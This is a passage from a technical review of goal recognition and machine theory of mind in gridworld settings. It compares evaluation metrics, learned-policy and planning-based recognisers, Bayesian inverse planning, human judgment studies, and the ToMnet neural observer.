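Under the yes-or-no definition, picking one candidate at random gives an average accuracy of 62.5 per cent and returning nothing gives 75 per cent, so a poor recogniser can look good. In the test by Abdelwahed and colleagues with several plans per goal, the recogniser saw 10 per cent of the actions and had to succeed on all five plans. Its accuracy was 76 per cent, but its precision was 13 per cent.

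A single paper can mix up the two definitions. Nageris and colleagues state that they use the yes-or-no version. For a two-goal MiniGrid problem at 10 per cent observability, they report that a planning-based recogniser had a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.5, so it must have returned both goals every time. Its accuracy should therefore be 0.5, but their table lists 1.0, which is correct only under the older definition.

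A single score also leaves out how early the recogniser found the goal. *Fact Probability Vector Based Goal Recognition* (2024) therefore computes mean precision separately for different fractions of the observations.

### Learned policies in place of a planner

The usual baseline is a method that Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner published in 2009 and 2010. It runs a planner for each candidate goal and checks how well the observed steps fit an optimal plan for that goal. Someone has to write a formal description of the world first, and the planner has to run while the observer waits for an answer.

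Amado and colleagues replaced the planner with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error. For each candidate goal *g*, a learner practised for 500 episodes, with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal, no other rewards and a discount of 0.9. The result is a table of values Q_g(s, a). Nearly all the computation happens before the observer sees a path, and afterwards it only has to compare the path with each table. The paper tries three ways of doing this:

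- MaxUtil adds up the Q-values of the observed moves and picks the goal with the highest total.
- The second measure turns each table into a policy by dividing every Q-value by the sum of the values for that state. It then uses a modified Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, to compare this policy with one that always makes the observed moves.
- Divergence Point looks for the first observed move to which the policy gives a probability of 0.1 or less. The later this happens, the better the goal fits.

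The researchers tested ten problems in each domain and chose candidate goals that were close together. With complete paths, the divergence measure identified every goal correctly. With 10 per cent of each path, its precision in the grid was 0.80, compared with 0.42 for the planning baseline.

Divergence Point did worse in the grid, where its precision on complete paths was 0.53, against 0.69 for the baseline. The researchers attribute this to the many equally short routes to a goal that lies diagonally from the start. After a step up, several goals therefore remain plausible, and the measure returns them all. Both methods had a recall of 0.9 on ten problems, so Divergence Point returned nine correct goals out of 17 and the baseline nine out of 13, a difference of only four wrong goals.

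The threshold may also be part of the problem. Once the values are fully learned, a step away from the goal has a Q-value 0.9² = 0.81 times that of the best move, because it wastes two moves. In a plain grid with four moves, that step would still have a probability of at least 0.22, so no move would fall to 0.1 and all the candidates would tie. In such a grid, the measure can separate goals only if training stops before all the values are learned.

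The learned policies did worse than the planning baseline when the grid paths were noisy and half of the steps were missing. The baseline had a precision of 0.64, and the best of the three measures reached 0.50. The accuracies are hard to compare because the paper describes four candidates per problem, but every accuracy it gives for the baseline is a multiple of 0.02, which fits ten problems with five candidates each.

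### A shared set of tests

*Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues, 2025) calls the field fragmented because papers differ in their input formats, assumptions about the actor and evaluation criteria. It releases two software libraries to address this. The first, gr-envs, contains the worlds: two MiniGrid maps (13 × 13 with walls and 9 × 9 with lava), a ball in a maze, a parking car and a robot arm. The second, gr-libs, contains six recognition algorithms and a fixed set of problems.

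Each problem has three to nine candidate goals, and each goal serves as the true one in turn. The observer sees 30, 50, 70 or 100 per cent of the path, as a prefix or as a random sample. A problem with five goals therefore has 40 tests, and a world with five problems has about 200. The libraries come with trained actors, so different groups can test on the same behaviour. The results include accuracy for each condition and the time each stage took.

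The timing matters because methods do most of their computation at different stages. The libraries divide a problem into three stages, in which the algorithm first learns about the world, then receives the candidate goals, and finally receives the observations. The planning baseline does most of its computation in the last stage, while the Q-learning method does most of its computation in the second and has to train again whenever the goals change.

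Shamir and Mirsky designed GRAML to avoid that retraining. It learns to judge whether two paths lead to the same goal. A neural network reads each path step by step and turns it into a list of numbers *v*, and the similarity of two paths is

exp(−Σᵢ |v₁[i] − v₂[i]|).

GRAML trains a network on pairs of paths from actors pursuing a set of practice goals. Each pair is labelled 1 if both paths lead to the same goal and 0 otherwise. For each new goal, GRAML needs only one example path, and it picks the goal whose example is most similar to the observed path.

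In MiniGrid, GRAML was slightly less accurate than the Q-learning method in all seven conditions. On complete paths, its accuracy was 82 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for the Q-learning method. But the Q-learning method needed more than two hours to learn a new set of goals. GRAML needed no further training if someone supplied the examples, or about 75 seconds per goal if a planner had to generate them.

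The libraries' published baseline table covers the ball, car and robot arm but neither MiniGrid map, so gridworld researchers do not yet have a full set of scores to compare with.

### What a score has to beat

That table shows why a score needs reference points. In one of the ball mazes, two algorithms have an accuracy of 0.219 whether they see 30, 50, 70 or 100 per cent of the path. Guessing among the five candidates would give 0.20. Since seeing more of the path made no difference, the algorithms were probably not using it at all.

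Chance in these gridworlds is one in five for the next move, a loss of 1.61, and one in four for the object taken. But an observer can beat chance without learning anything about the individual actor. Rabinowitz and colleagues' observer predicted the next move better than chance even with no past episodes, because it had learned what all the actors have in common, such as moving away from corners and taking the only object within reach. To show that it has inferred something about a particular actor, an observer has to score better with that actor's past episodes than it does without them.

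Another check is to give the observer the wrong history. Rabinowitz and colleagues shuffled the observer network's summaries of past behaviour among the actors in a batch. For actors that were trained networks, this raised the loss on the next move from 0.86 to 1.62, so the observer was relying on the history. A similar network without history had a loss of 1.12. Shuffling was worse than having no history because the observer based its predictions on the wrong actor's behaviour. The benefit of history is therefore the drop from 1.12 to 0.86, and measuring it from 1.62 would overstate it.

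Doering and colleagues separate the sources of information differently. One of their baselines ranks destinations only by how often the pedestrian visited them in the past, and another uses only the current trip. An observer that combines both kinds of evidence should do better than either baseline.

The Bayes-optimal observer is at the other end of the scale. It applies Bayes' rule with the true model of how the actors were generated, and no observer with the same information can have a better expected score. Rabinowitz and colleagues calculated this optimum for their random actors, but not for the actors that plan. Doering and colleagues use an approximation that combines past visits with how well each step fits a nearly shortest route to each destination.

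Without such a ceiling, a score of 60 per cent is hard to judge. Nageris and colleagues measure the ambiguity of their problems by the largest number of steps an optimal actor can take before an observer could tell its goal. In two of their MiniGrid problems, this is six steps out of nine. An observer that saw only the first half of such a path could only guess between the goals that still fit.

### New maps, new actors and new kinds of actor

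An observer's success on new data can mean success with a familiar actor on a new map, an unfamiliar actor of a known kind, or a kind of actor that was absent from its training.

The first protocol always tests the observer on new maps, since each query comes from a newly generated maze. With held-out actors, it also tests the observer on new individuals, although in the value-iteration population these hardly differ from the old ones. Doering and colleagues make their test harder by holding out two of their ten belief configurations, so the test includes combinations of open and closed places that were not in the training data.

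A new kind of actor is a much harder test, because what the observer learned about the old kind can mislead it. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained observers on one population of random actors and tested them on another. For example, an observer might be Bayes-optimal for actors that nearly always repeat the same move (a concentration of 0.01). After seeing a single move by an actor from a more varied population (a concentration of 3), its expected loss on the next move would be 3.50, far worse than the 1.61 it would get by guessing evenly among the moves. The best possible prediction would give 1.60.

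A network trained on both populations learned to work out which kind of actor it was watching. That solves this particular problem, but then neither kind of actor is new to the network.

Goal-recognition tests usually keep the map and the candidate goals fixed and vary the path. Amado and colleagues would need to train new Q-tables for a different maze. GRAML and the gr-libs problems add new goals in a known world, which the first protocol doesn't test because its four objects stay the same. A few studies also change the kind of actor slightly. Nageris and colleagues, for example, trained their recogniser's policies with one reinforcement-learning algorithm and generated the test paths with another. Both algorithms still optimise for reaching the goal efficiently, so this is a much smaller change than replacing a planner with an actor that wanders or makes systematic mistakes.

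### Probabilities as well as first choices

Top-choice accuracy counts how often the answer the observer rates most likely is correct. It ignores how confident the observer was, even though the evidence often fits more than one answer. In the population where a fifth of the actors are greedy, an actor that walks to the nearest object is about equally likely to be greedy or to prefer that object. Suppose that object was green, and in the next maze green is far away and blue is close. A good observer should give green and blue about 50 per cent each.

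Another observer might give green 99 per cent and blue 1 per cent. Over many such cases, both observers would name the right object about half the time, so their top-choice accuracy would be the same. But the average loss, −log of the probability given to the object the actor took, would be 0.69 for the first and 2.31 for the second.

The logarithmic loss has this effect because it is lowest when the observer reports the true probability. If an event has probability *p* and the observer reports *q*, the expected loss is

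−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

and its minimum is at q = p. An observer whose probabilities match how often things happen is called calibrated. Of all the predictions it makes with 70 per cent confidence, about 70 per cent come true. Anyone who acts on the predictions needs this. Amado and colleagues give the example of a kitchen robot that fetches utensils for a cook. If the robot is only 51 per cent sure what the cook is making, it may do better to wait.

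Most goal-recognition papers report only accuracy, precision, recall and F-score, which don't measure calibration. Nageris and colleagues add a confidence score, which is the difference in probability between the two most likely goals, divided by the higher probability. When their MiniGrid recogniser and two older ones saw at least half of each path, all three had perfect scores on the standard measures, but average confidence was 71 per cent for the new method and 9 and 13 per cent for the others. Higher confidence is an advantage, as the researchers claim, on problems that a method always gets right, but a recogniser that was always certain would have the highest possible confidence even when it was wrong. Testing whether confidence is justified requires comparing it with how often the answers are correct, over many problems that include ambiguous ones. This study's ten problems per setting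 are too few for that.

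## Inferring goals by inverting a planner

In inverse planning, a Bayesian observer uses a planner to predict what an actor would do under each hypothesis about its goals, then favours the hypotheses that fit the actor's moves.

### What an optimal path proves

Suppose first that the actor never makes a mistake. The comparison of green and orange in the opening scene then works for any two objects. If an optimal actor takes object *j*, which is dⱼ steps away, and not object *k*, which is dₖ steps away, then

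rⱼ − rₖ ≥ c · (dⱼ − dₖ),

where c is the cost of a step. For example, an actor that walks 8 steps to orange when green is 3 steps away, at 0.01 per step, must value orange at least 0.05 more than green. At a step cost of 0.5 the gap would have to be at least 2.5, so, as in the opening scene, the actor can't be greedy.

A trip to the nearer object is weaker evidence of an actor's preferences than a trip to the farther one. If an actor with a step cost of 0.01 takes a green object 3 steps away instead of an orange one 8 steps away, the green object's reward could still be up to 0.05 lower than the orange one's. If the actor is greedy, the same choice is consistent with any pair of rewards.

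Bounds from different maps can be combined. Suppose the actor that walked 8 steps to orange is later 2 steps from green and 20 steps from orange, and takes green. Orange can then be worth at most 0.18 more than green, so the gap lies between 0.05 and 0.18.

Bayes' rule turns this reasoning into probabilities. Each hypothesis has a prior, which is its probability before the actor moves. A move's likelihood is its probability if the hypothesis is true. For an actor that never errs and breaks ties at random, as Rabinowitz and colleagues' value-iteration actors do, the likelihood is 1/m for each of the m optimal moves and zero for any other move.

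Ties between equally good moves also help distinguish goals. Suppose one object lies straight to the right on an open grid and another lies up and to the right. An actor heading for the first has one best move, while an actor heading for the second has two. If the two goals were initially equally likely, a step to the right raises the probability of the first to two thirds.

This observer fails as soon as an actor makes a mistake. If a step is wrong under every hypothesis, they all get a likelihood of zero, and Bayes' rule then divides zero by zero.

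### Allowing for mistakes

The usual remedy is to assume that the actor is Boltzmann-rational, so that bad moves are unlikely instead of impossible. For each goal *g*, the observer runs a planner to get the action values Q_g, and turns them into likelihoods:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q_g(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q_g(s, a′)).

It then multiplies the prior by the likelihood of every move so far:

P(g | a₁, …, aₜ) ∝ P(g) · P(a₁ | s₁, g) · … · P(aₜ | sₜ, g).

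Rescaling the result so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives the posterior. The observer can compute it one move at a time, because the posterior after one move serves as the prior for the next.

Many observers start with equal priors for all goals, but *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) gives higher priors to goals that the actor can reach with shorter plans.

The seven-cell corridor from the section on optimal behaviour is a convenient test, with A in cell 0, B in cell 6 and a step cost of 0.01. The actor starts in cell 2 and can only move left or right. It values one object at 0.98 and the other at 0.02, but the observer doesn't know which object it values more and gives each possibility a prior of 0.5.

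Whichever object the actor prefers, a step towards it is worth 0.02 more than a step away. At β = 100 the actor therefore takes the better step 88 per cent of the time, so a step to the right raises the probability of B to 0.88. The actor then continues to B:

| Moves seen | Probability of B at β = 10 | Probability of B at β = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One step right | 0.55 | 0.88 |
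| Two steps right | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Three steps right | 0.65 | 0.998 |
| Four steps right, onto B | 0.9999 | almost 1 |

Each of the first three steps multiplies the odds on B by exp(0.02β), which is 7.4 at β = 100 but only 1.2 at β = 10. At the lower value, the actor would have to take 20 such steps before the observer assigned B a probability of 0.98.

The last step has a much larger effect because the actor can't undo it. An actor that prefers A could still turn round in cell 5 and earn 0.93. Stepping onto B would end the episode with 0.01, so this step reduces its reward by 0.92 instead of 0.02. An observer that assumes a lot of noise therefore gets nearly all its evidence about the actor's goal from seeing it take an object.

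A step back exactly cancels a step forward. After two steps right and one left, the probability of B is 0.88 at β = 100, the same as after a single step right. The change of direction has no further effect on this observer's inference, although a person might think the actor had changed its mind.

### Choosing the amount of noise

The same two steps therefore justify either near certainty or a weak guess, depending on β. An observer that assumes too low a β will be right about an optimal actor but far less confident than it should be, while one that assumes too high a β will be confident even when it is wrong. For example, if the actor's real β is 10 and the observer assumes 100, after one step the observer is 88 per cent sure of the goal but right only 55 per cent of the time. Its average logarithmic loss is 1.03, worse than the 0.69 it would get by assigning each object a probability of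 50 per cent.

The value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, because only the product of β and the gap in value matters. Multiplying all rewards and step costs by 100 and dividing β by 100 would not change the observer's answers.

A benchmark designer who generated the actors knows the right β. Otherwise the observer needs an estimate. Doering and colleagues used an approximate Bayes-optimal observer as a reference and tuned its β on validation data. The observer identified the right destination out of 24 for 34.8 per cent of trips when it saw half of the route, and for 93.1 per cent when it saw all of it. Predictions from past visits alone were right for 12.3 per cent of trips. One of the neural networks in the study did slightly better than the observer at the halfway point, with 36.3 per cent. This is possible because the observer has to estimate the pedestrian's preferences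 from a few past trips, so its accuracy isn't a strict upper limit.

Fitting β to the data also can't repair every error in the model. *NIPE* notes that Boltzmann noise accounts for deviations from optimal behaviour that are not systematic. The noise doesn't account for an actor that always makes the same mistake, a problem discussed in a later section.

### Do people reason this way?

Baker and colleagues compared four observers with human viewers in their 2009 maze study. All four assume that the actor is Boltzmann-rational and wants to reach its goal in as few steps as possible, but they make different assumptions about its goals:

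- The fixed-goal model assumes that the actor pursues a single goal until it gets there.
- The changing-goal model allows the actor to switch to another goal after any move, with a set probability.
- The subgoal model allows the actor to visit another place on the way to its final goal.
- The last-move rule looks only at the most recent move. It is the same as the changing-goal model with a switching probability of 1.

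In the corridor, this assumption can change which goal the observer thinks is more likely. Suppose that before each new step, there is a 25 per cent chance that the actor picks its goal again at random. After two steps right and one left, at β = 100, the probability that its current goal is B is 0.43, so A is more likely. If the goal is fixed, the probability of B is 0.88.

In the first experiment, viewers saw 99 partial paths. A wall stood between the start and the goals, and in some mazes it had a gap. When the actor walked around a solid wall, which was the shortest route to both A and B, viewers gave the two goals similar probabilities. When the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B, viewers rated B much lower, since an actor that wanted B would have used the gap. Inverse planning leads to the same inference, because walking around the wall is an unnecessary detour for an actor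 that wants B.

A second experiment showed 16 people the longer paths and asked what the actor had been aiming for at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched an actor reach its goal, sometimes by way of the same intermediate place each time. They then judged whether it would take the direct route from a new starting point or go through that place again. The table gives the correlation between each model and the average human rating, where 1 would be a perfect linear match:

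| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last-move rule | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The fixed-goal model can explain a detour only as noise. In the first experiment, it fitted people best at β = 0.5, while the changing-goal model fitted them best at β = 2. The same actor can therefore look careless under the fixed-goal model but fairly careful, with a new goal, under the changing-goal model.

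The last-move rule's score of 0.96 in the first experiment is weak evidence against inverse planning, because most of the paths led so clearly to one goal that all four models gave similar answers. The rule's outliers all came from mazes with a gap, at moments when the actor's latest moves fitted both A and B. Viewers who had seen the actor go around the wall rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while under the rule they were about equally likely.

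No single model matched the viewers best in all three experiments. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose the kind of goal that best explains all the paths they have seen. To support this, they calculated the probability of the full set of paths in each experiment under each model. In every experiment, the model that gave the highest probability was also the one that best matched the viewers.

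All these correlations are with average ratings, so a good fit doesn't show that each viewer reasoned like the model.

### Inferring beliefs and desires together

In the maze study the actor could see everything, so the observer only had to infer its goal. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) uses an actor with a limited view, a student who wants lunch from a Korean, Lebanese or Mexican food truck. The campus has two parking spots, one hidden behind a building. The student walks past the Korean truck in the near spot, goes around the building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and returns to the Korean truck.

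Viewers concluded that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot, although that truck never appears in the scene. If he had liked Korean food best, he would have stopped at the first truck, and if he had liked Lebanese food best, he would have stayed at the second.

The detour also reveals something about his beliefs, but only in combination with his desires. Suppose that going to look adds 20 steps to his trip whatever he finds, at a cost of 0.01 each, and that he thinks the Mexican truck is there with probability *p*. The detour is worth making if

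p · (r(Mexican) − r(Korean)) > 0.20.

If he values Mexican food 0.8 more than Korean, he only needs to think that *p* is above 0.25. If the difference is 0.4, he needs to think that *p* is above 0.5. A weaker preference produces the same walk if his estimate of *p* is higher, so the observer has to consider his preference and his belief together.

The full model divides this into separate steps:

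P(B₀, B₁, D, P, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) · P(B₁ | P, B₀) · P(P | S) · P(B₀, D, S).

The rightmost factor is a prior over the student's initial beliefs B₀, his desires D and the situation S. The next factor to the left is the probability of what he sees, P, which depends on his line of sight. He then updates his beliefs to B₁ and chooses an action A that suits those beliefs and his desires, with Boltzmann noise. For a longer path, the model repeats these steps after each move.

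The researchers compared the full model with two reduced versions and a model based on motion cues. One reduced version assumes that the student always knows where the trucks are, and the other assumes that walking takes no effort. The cue-based model predicts ratings directly from whether the student moves towards each truck, using ten weights fitted to the human answers. In the first experiment, 16 people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenes.

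A second experiment reversed the task, asking 176 participants to infer from the actor's path where each of three food carts was. They could not see the carts, but they knew which one the actor liked best, second best and least, and that his top two might be closed. In one scene, the actor looks into the north hall, then the west hall, and goes back to eat in the north. The north cart must be his second choice and the west cart his favourite, but closed. Otherwise he would have stayed at one of them or gone on to look in the east.

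| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Actor always knows the truth | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Both reduced models lose nearly all their ability to predict judgments about beliefs. An observer that thinks the student knows where the trucks are can't explain why he went to look. If the observer assumes that walking takes no effort, the student could go and look without expecting to find anything, so his detour reveals little about what he believed. Both models also predict judgments about desires less well, which supports the paper's argument that the observer has to infer beliefs and desires jointly even if it only needs one of them.

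The 73 scenes fall into seven types, depending on which trucks are present and what the student does. Once the researchers controlled for type, the full model's predictions for individual scenes had almost no correlation with people's ratings of desires (0.07) and only a modest one with their ratings of beliefs (0.28). So the model mostly predicts how ratings differ between types, rather than how they vary with the exact layout. The motion cues matched the belief ratings as well as the full model did, although their predictions mostly fell into two clusters. The researchers left out five scenes in which the student's path did not fit their assumption of rational behaviour.

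### Planning only as far as needed

These observers need the value of every move under every hypothesis before they can interpret the first step. That is easy in a small maze, but the number of states grows quickly once the actor can pick up keys and open doors. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) avoids much of this work by assuming that the actor doesn't plan everything in advance.

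Their actor looks for a plan until it reaches a limit on the number of states it may explore. The limit is random, with an average of 38 at the settings used for most of the tests. The actor searches with A\*, a standard method that explores promising states first. It picks the next state to explore with probability proportional to

exp(−f / τ),

where f is the cost of getting to that state plus an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, and τ controls how random the search is. When it reaches the limit, the actor carries out the partial plan it has found and then plans again.

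The observer's algorithm is called sequential inverse plan search. It keeps a collection of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan, with ten guesses per goal in the main tests. After each observation, the algorithm does the following:

1. It checks whether each guess already includes a plan for the current moment, and runs the planner only for those that don't.
2. It compares the state each guess predicts with the state it observed, allowing for some observation noise, and adjusts the weight of the guess.
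3. It adds up the weights of the guesses for each goal to estimate the posterior.

If a few guesses hold most of the weight, the algorithm can drop the weak guesses and copy the strong ones. It can also bring back a discarded goal that has become plausible again.

This model can infer goals from plans that fail. One test maze contains locked doors, keys that work only once, and three coloured gems. An actor that wants the blue gem uses its first key on a door without realising that it needed to collect two other keys first, and it can no longer reach the gem. Recognisers that assume the goal is always achievable can't then infer blue, and a complete planner would rate the move as a serious mistake. But a short search could easily produce the move, since the door is on the way to the blue gem, so the algorithm infers that blue is the goal.

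In a pilot study, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed eight people ten paths, six of which were inefficient or failed. The algorithm's answers correlated at 0.89 with the average human rating. An observer that used value iteration and Boltzmann noise reached 0.51, even though the researchers gave it in advance the states that would come up. On one path, the actor turns back to fetch a second key. People switched their guess from the yellow gem to the blue one, while the value-iteration observer continued to give yellow a high probability. The researchers explain that under Boltzmann noise, an actor is fairly likely to undo its own moves, as happened in the corridor.

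The savings depend on the size of the world. The table compares the algorithm with ordinary value iteration, which had no advance information about the states. Accuracy is the share of problems in which the observer ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the path.

| | Taxi | Doors, keys and gems |
|---|---|---|
| States | 125 | about 100,000 |
| Accuracy, plan search | 67% | 74% |
| Accuracy, value iteration | 92% | 33% |
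| Average time per step, plan search | 2.55 s | 0.86 s |
| Average time per step, value iteration | 0.16 s | 154 s |

In the larger world, value iteration had not produced usable values after 250,000 updates, so the observer could only guess among three gems. In the taxi world, where a taxi carries a passenger across a small grid, value iteration was faster and more accurate than plan search at this point. Rabinowitz and colleagues' mazes are about the same size as the taxi world, so a designer who wants a Bayesian baseline for them has little reason to use plan search.

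Two details of the comparison favoured the new algorithm. The inefficient paths came from the same model of the actor, with the same settings, that the algorithm uses. The value-iteration observer modelled the actor's behaviour as very noisy. With a reward of 1 at the goal, a discount of 0.9 and a β of 1, the best move is at most 1.2 times as likely as a wasted step that the actor can undo. In a cybersecurity task with 20 goals, the version with advance knowledge always ranked the true goal first by the halfway point, but gave it an average probability of only 0.24. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute their algorithm's higher probabilities to its model of planning, but the noise setting may explain part of the difference.

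The algorithm also did reasonably well on actors it was not designed for. It ranked the true goal first in 79 per cent of the gem problems when the paths came from five people, and in 58 per cent when they came from Boltzmann-rational actors.

Later work keeps the idea of limited planning but changes the details. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), the actor improves its action-value estimates with a short search at each step, then chooses a move by the Boltzmann rule. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) uses sequential inverse plan search to precompute probabilities for an agent's goals and beliefs.

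### What a Bayesian observer costs

In general, the observer has to solve one planning problem for every hypothesis. For Rabinowitz and colleagues' goal-seeking actors, eight could be enough, one for each combination of four favourite objects and two step costs. At about 18,000 comparisons each, they would take about 145,000 comparisons per maze. If the observer divided the total reward among the objects in steps of 0.1, there would be 286 possible reward functions and 572 planning problems, or about 10 million comparisons. Even that is manageable, and in these mazes the observer can do less work, because the distances to the objects are the same whatever the actor wants. It can measure them once and use them for every reward function.

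The problem is much harder when the observer must also account for the actor's beliefs. An actor that can't see the whole map needs a plan that covers everything it might find, and the observer must compute such a plan for each combination of desires and initial beliefs. In the food-cart experiment, Baker and colleagues computed plans for 24 possible worlds and for each belief the actor might start with. They note that optimal planning of this kind is intractable in general, and they used approximate methods for their small maps.

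Choosing good maps can reduce the number of paths the observer needs. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) selects environments by how much the observer should learn about the actor from them. Calculating this takes many more rounds of inference, so it makes most sense when paths are hard to collect, as they are with people.

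The second drawback is that someone has to specify by hand the possible goals, the penalty for each action, what the actor can see and how it makes mistakes. A benchmark's designer can copy all of this from the program that made the actors. Doering and colleagues warn that such hand-written assumptions rarely hold outside controlled settings, and that performance can suffer when real behaviour violates them. Ying and colleagues use a language model to write the description of the actor and its world, and Gelpí and colleagues also combine inverse planning with a language model. *Who Knows What* (2026) describes other work that automatically chooses which mental states to include in the model.

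Rabinowitz and colleagues designed their neural network to avoid both costs.

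## Neural observers trained on simulated actors

Rabinowitz and colleagues' ToMnet learns from millions of examples how actors tend to behave. It contains no planner and no list of possible goals. Nearly all the computation happens during training, before the network sees the actor it has to predict, and each prediction then takes one pass through the network.

The researchers call this approach meta-learning, or learning to learn. In each training example, the network sees some of one actor's past behaviour and predicts what that actor does next. Because the examples come from many actors, memorising a few of them doesn't help much, so the network has to learn which features of an actor's past help predict its future. In Bayesian terms, the trained weights act as a prior over actors, and the network's summary of one actor's past acts as a posterior.

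### The three parts of ToMnet

ToMnet receives each step of a path as a stack of 11 × 11 grids. One grid marks the walls, another marks the actor's position, and each of the four objects has its own. Five more grids encode the actor's move. Three networks process this information:

- The character network reads the actor's past episodes and reduces them to a short summary, usually two or eight numbers.
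- The mental-state network reads the current episode so far and produces 32 numbers for every cell of the maze. The researchers leave it out when the question is about the start of a new episode, because there is nothing yet to read.
- The prediction network combines both summaries with the current state of the maze. It has separate outputs for the next move, the object the actor will take and the cells it will visit.

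The character network handles each past episode separately and adds up the results:

e = f(τ₁) + f(τ₂) + … + f(τ_N),

where τⱼ is the path in episode *j* and f is the learned network. The order of the episodes therefore makes no difference, and consistent evidence accumulates. A Bayesian observer's calculation has a similar form, because it adds up the log-likelihoods of separate episodes.

All three networks learn together from prediction error alone. They are named for their inputs, and the training does not require the "mental state" to correspond to a goal or a belief.

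### Random actors

The simplest test used the random actors, which ignore the maze. Actors drawn with the same concentration formed a family. The researchers generated 1,000 actors from each family and trained a separate ToMnet on them. Each network received up to ten single moves by an actor and predicted that actor's first move in a new maze.

By the formula for the ideal prediction, a move that an actor has made five times out of five gets a probability of 99 per cent in the family with a concentration of 0.01, and 40 per cent in the family with a concentration of 3. ToMnet's predictions closely followed the formula. When its summary had only two numbers, they reflected the actor's most frequent move and how often the actor had made it. The ideal calculation uses the same counts. Each network also did worse on actors from other families, as the formula predicts for an observer with the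 wrong prior.

Rabinowitz and colleagues don't find this surprising, since earlier work had shown that networks trained by meta-learning can approximate Bayesian inference. The experiment is still a useful check because it is the only one in the paper that compares the network's predictions with the best possible ones.

### Actors that plan

The next actors used value iteration. In the first experiment with them, ToMnet saw one complete path and then predicted the actor's behaviour from its starting position in a new maze. The researchers show the predictions for an example actor and report that these "qualitatively matched" the true behaviour, but give no accuracy figure.

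The object is easy to predict in this experiment. Nearly every actor wants a single object, and its path ends there unless walls are in the way, so an observer could name that object again. Predicting the moves is harder because the network has to find a way around the walls of a maze it has never seen, and it can learn to do this only from examples.

The second experiment rules out this shortcut. ToMnet received between zero and ten snapshots, each showing a single move in a different maze, so the snapshots usually didn't show which object the actor reached. For example, an actor might step left in one maze, where the blue and pink objects are on the left, and up in another, where the pink and green objects are above it. Each move alone leaves two candidates, but only pink fits both. To infer this, an observer must relate each move to the positions of the objects and combine the results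 across mazes.

ToMnet gave the actor's true move a higher average probability when it had more snapshots. With no snapshots, it didn't predict a general pull towards any one object, but once it had some, its predicted moves led towards the actor's favourite. It also learned what actors do when walls shut them in with a single object. In one maze, it predicted that such an actor would take the blue object even if the actor preferred the pink one. This experiment is the paper's best evidence that ToMnet can infer goals.

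The researchers also plotted the two-number summaries of 100 actors. Actors with the same favourite object lay close together, even when the network had been trained to predict only the next move. The plot shows that ToMnet had recovered the favourite object, but it gives little information about the rest of the reward function, which hardly affects how these actors behave.

In the third experiment, a fifth of the actors were greedy, and ToMnet received up to five complete paths. After one path in which the actor walked far to an orange object, ToMnet predicted that the actor would take the orange object from any starting cell in the new maze. After one path in which the actor walked a short way to a green object, it mostly predicted that the actor would take a nearby object.

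Both predictions are sensible, but the pictures show only the most probable object for each starting cell. The short walk fits a greedy actor about as well as one that prefers green, and the pictures don't show whether the network's prediction reflected that uncertainty.

A second past maze would help only if a greedy actor and an actor that prefers green would behave differently in it. If green is again the nearest object, both take it and the odds stay the same. If blue is nearest, the greedy actor takes it and the other walks past it. The paper reports no scores for such cases.

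### Actors that are trained networks

The remaining actors were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. They earned 1 for reaching a subgoal and another 1 for taking their preferred object, and lost 0.005 per move. Taking any other object ended the episode without a reward. There were three kinds:

- Blind actors could not see the maze. They knew only their last move and last reward, but could remember earlier ones.
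- Memoryless actors saw a window of five cells by five and reacted only to what was in it.
- Actors with memory had the same window and could also remember what they had seen.

Rabinowitz and colleagues used 120 actors for training and 120 for testing. ToMnet's input was four complete past episodes by an actor and the current episode up to a random moment. The input did not identify the kind of actor, but ToMnet's predictions differed correctly between kinds. It predicted that blind actors would go straight until they hit a wall, that memoryless actors would take objects as they came across them, and that actors with memory would explore the interior and look for the subgoal.

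The paper does give scores for these actors, and the table shows the losses on the test actors (lower is better). In the last three rows, the researchers gave the prediction network other actors' summaries.

| ToMnet with | Next move | Object taken | Future positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither summary | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| Character summary only | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| Mental-state summary only | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
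| Both summaries | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |
| Both, character shuffled | 1.69 | 0.78 | 3.19 |
| Both, mental state shuffled | 1.20 | 0.23 | 2.33 |
| Both, both shuffled | 2.02 | 0.77 | 3.31 |

A loss of 1.12 means giving the true move a probability of 33 per cent, and a loss of 0.73 means 48 per cent. The object losses are so low that they are probably averaged over the objects, although the paper's formula sums them. With averaging, giving each of four objects a probability of 25 per cent would produce a loss of 0.56.

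The past episodes matter most for predicting the object. The character summary alone lowers that loss by 0.20, and adding the mental-state summary lowers it by only another 0.02. For the next move, the character summary alone lowers the loss by 0.26 and the mental-state summary alone by 0.14, and using both lowers it by 0.39, nearly the sum of the two. This makes sense because what an actor wants stays the same between episodes, while its next move also depends on what it has already seen and done in the current one.

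Shuffling the character summaries worsens predictions of both the object and the next move. With the wrong mental-state summary, the object loss is 0.23, still lower than the 0.36 with no summaries.

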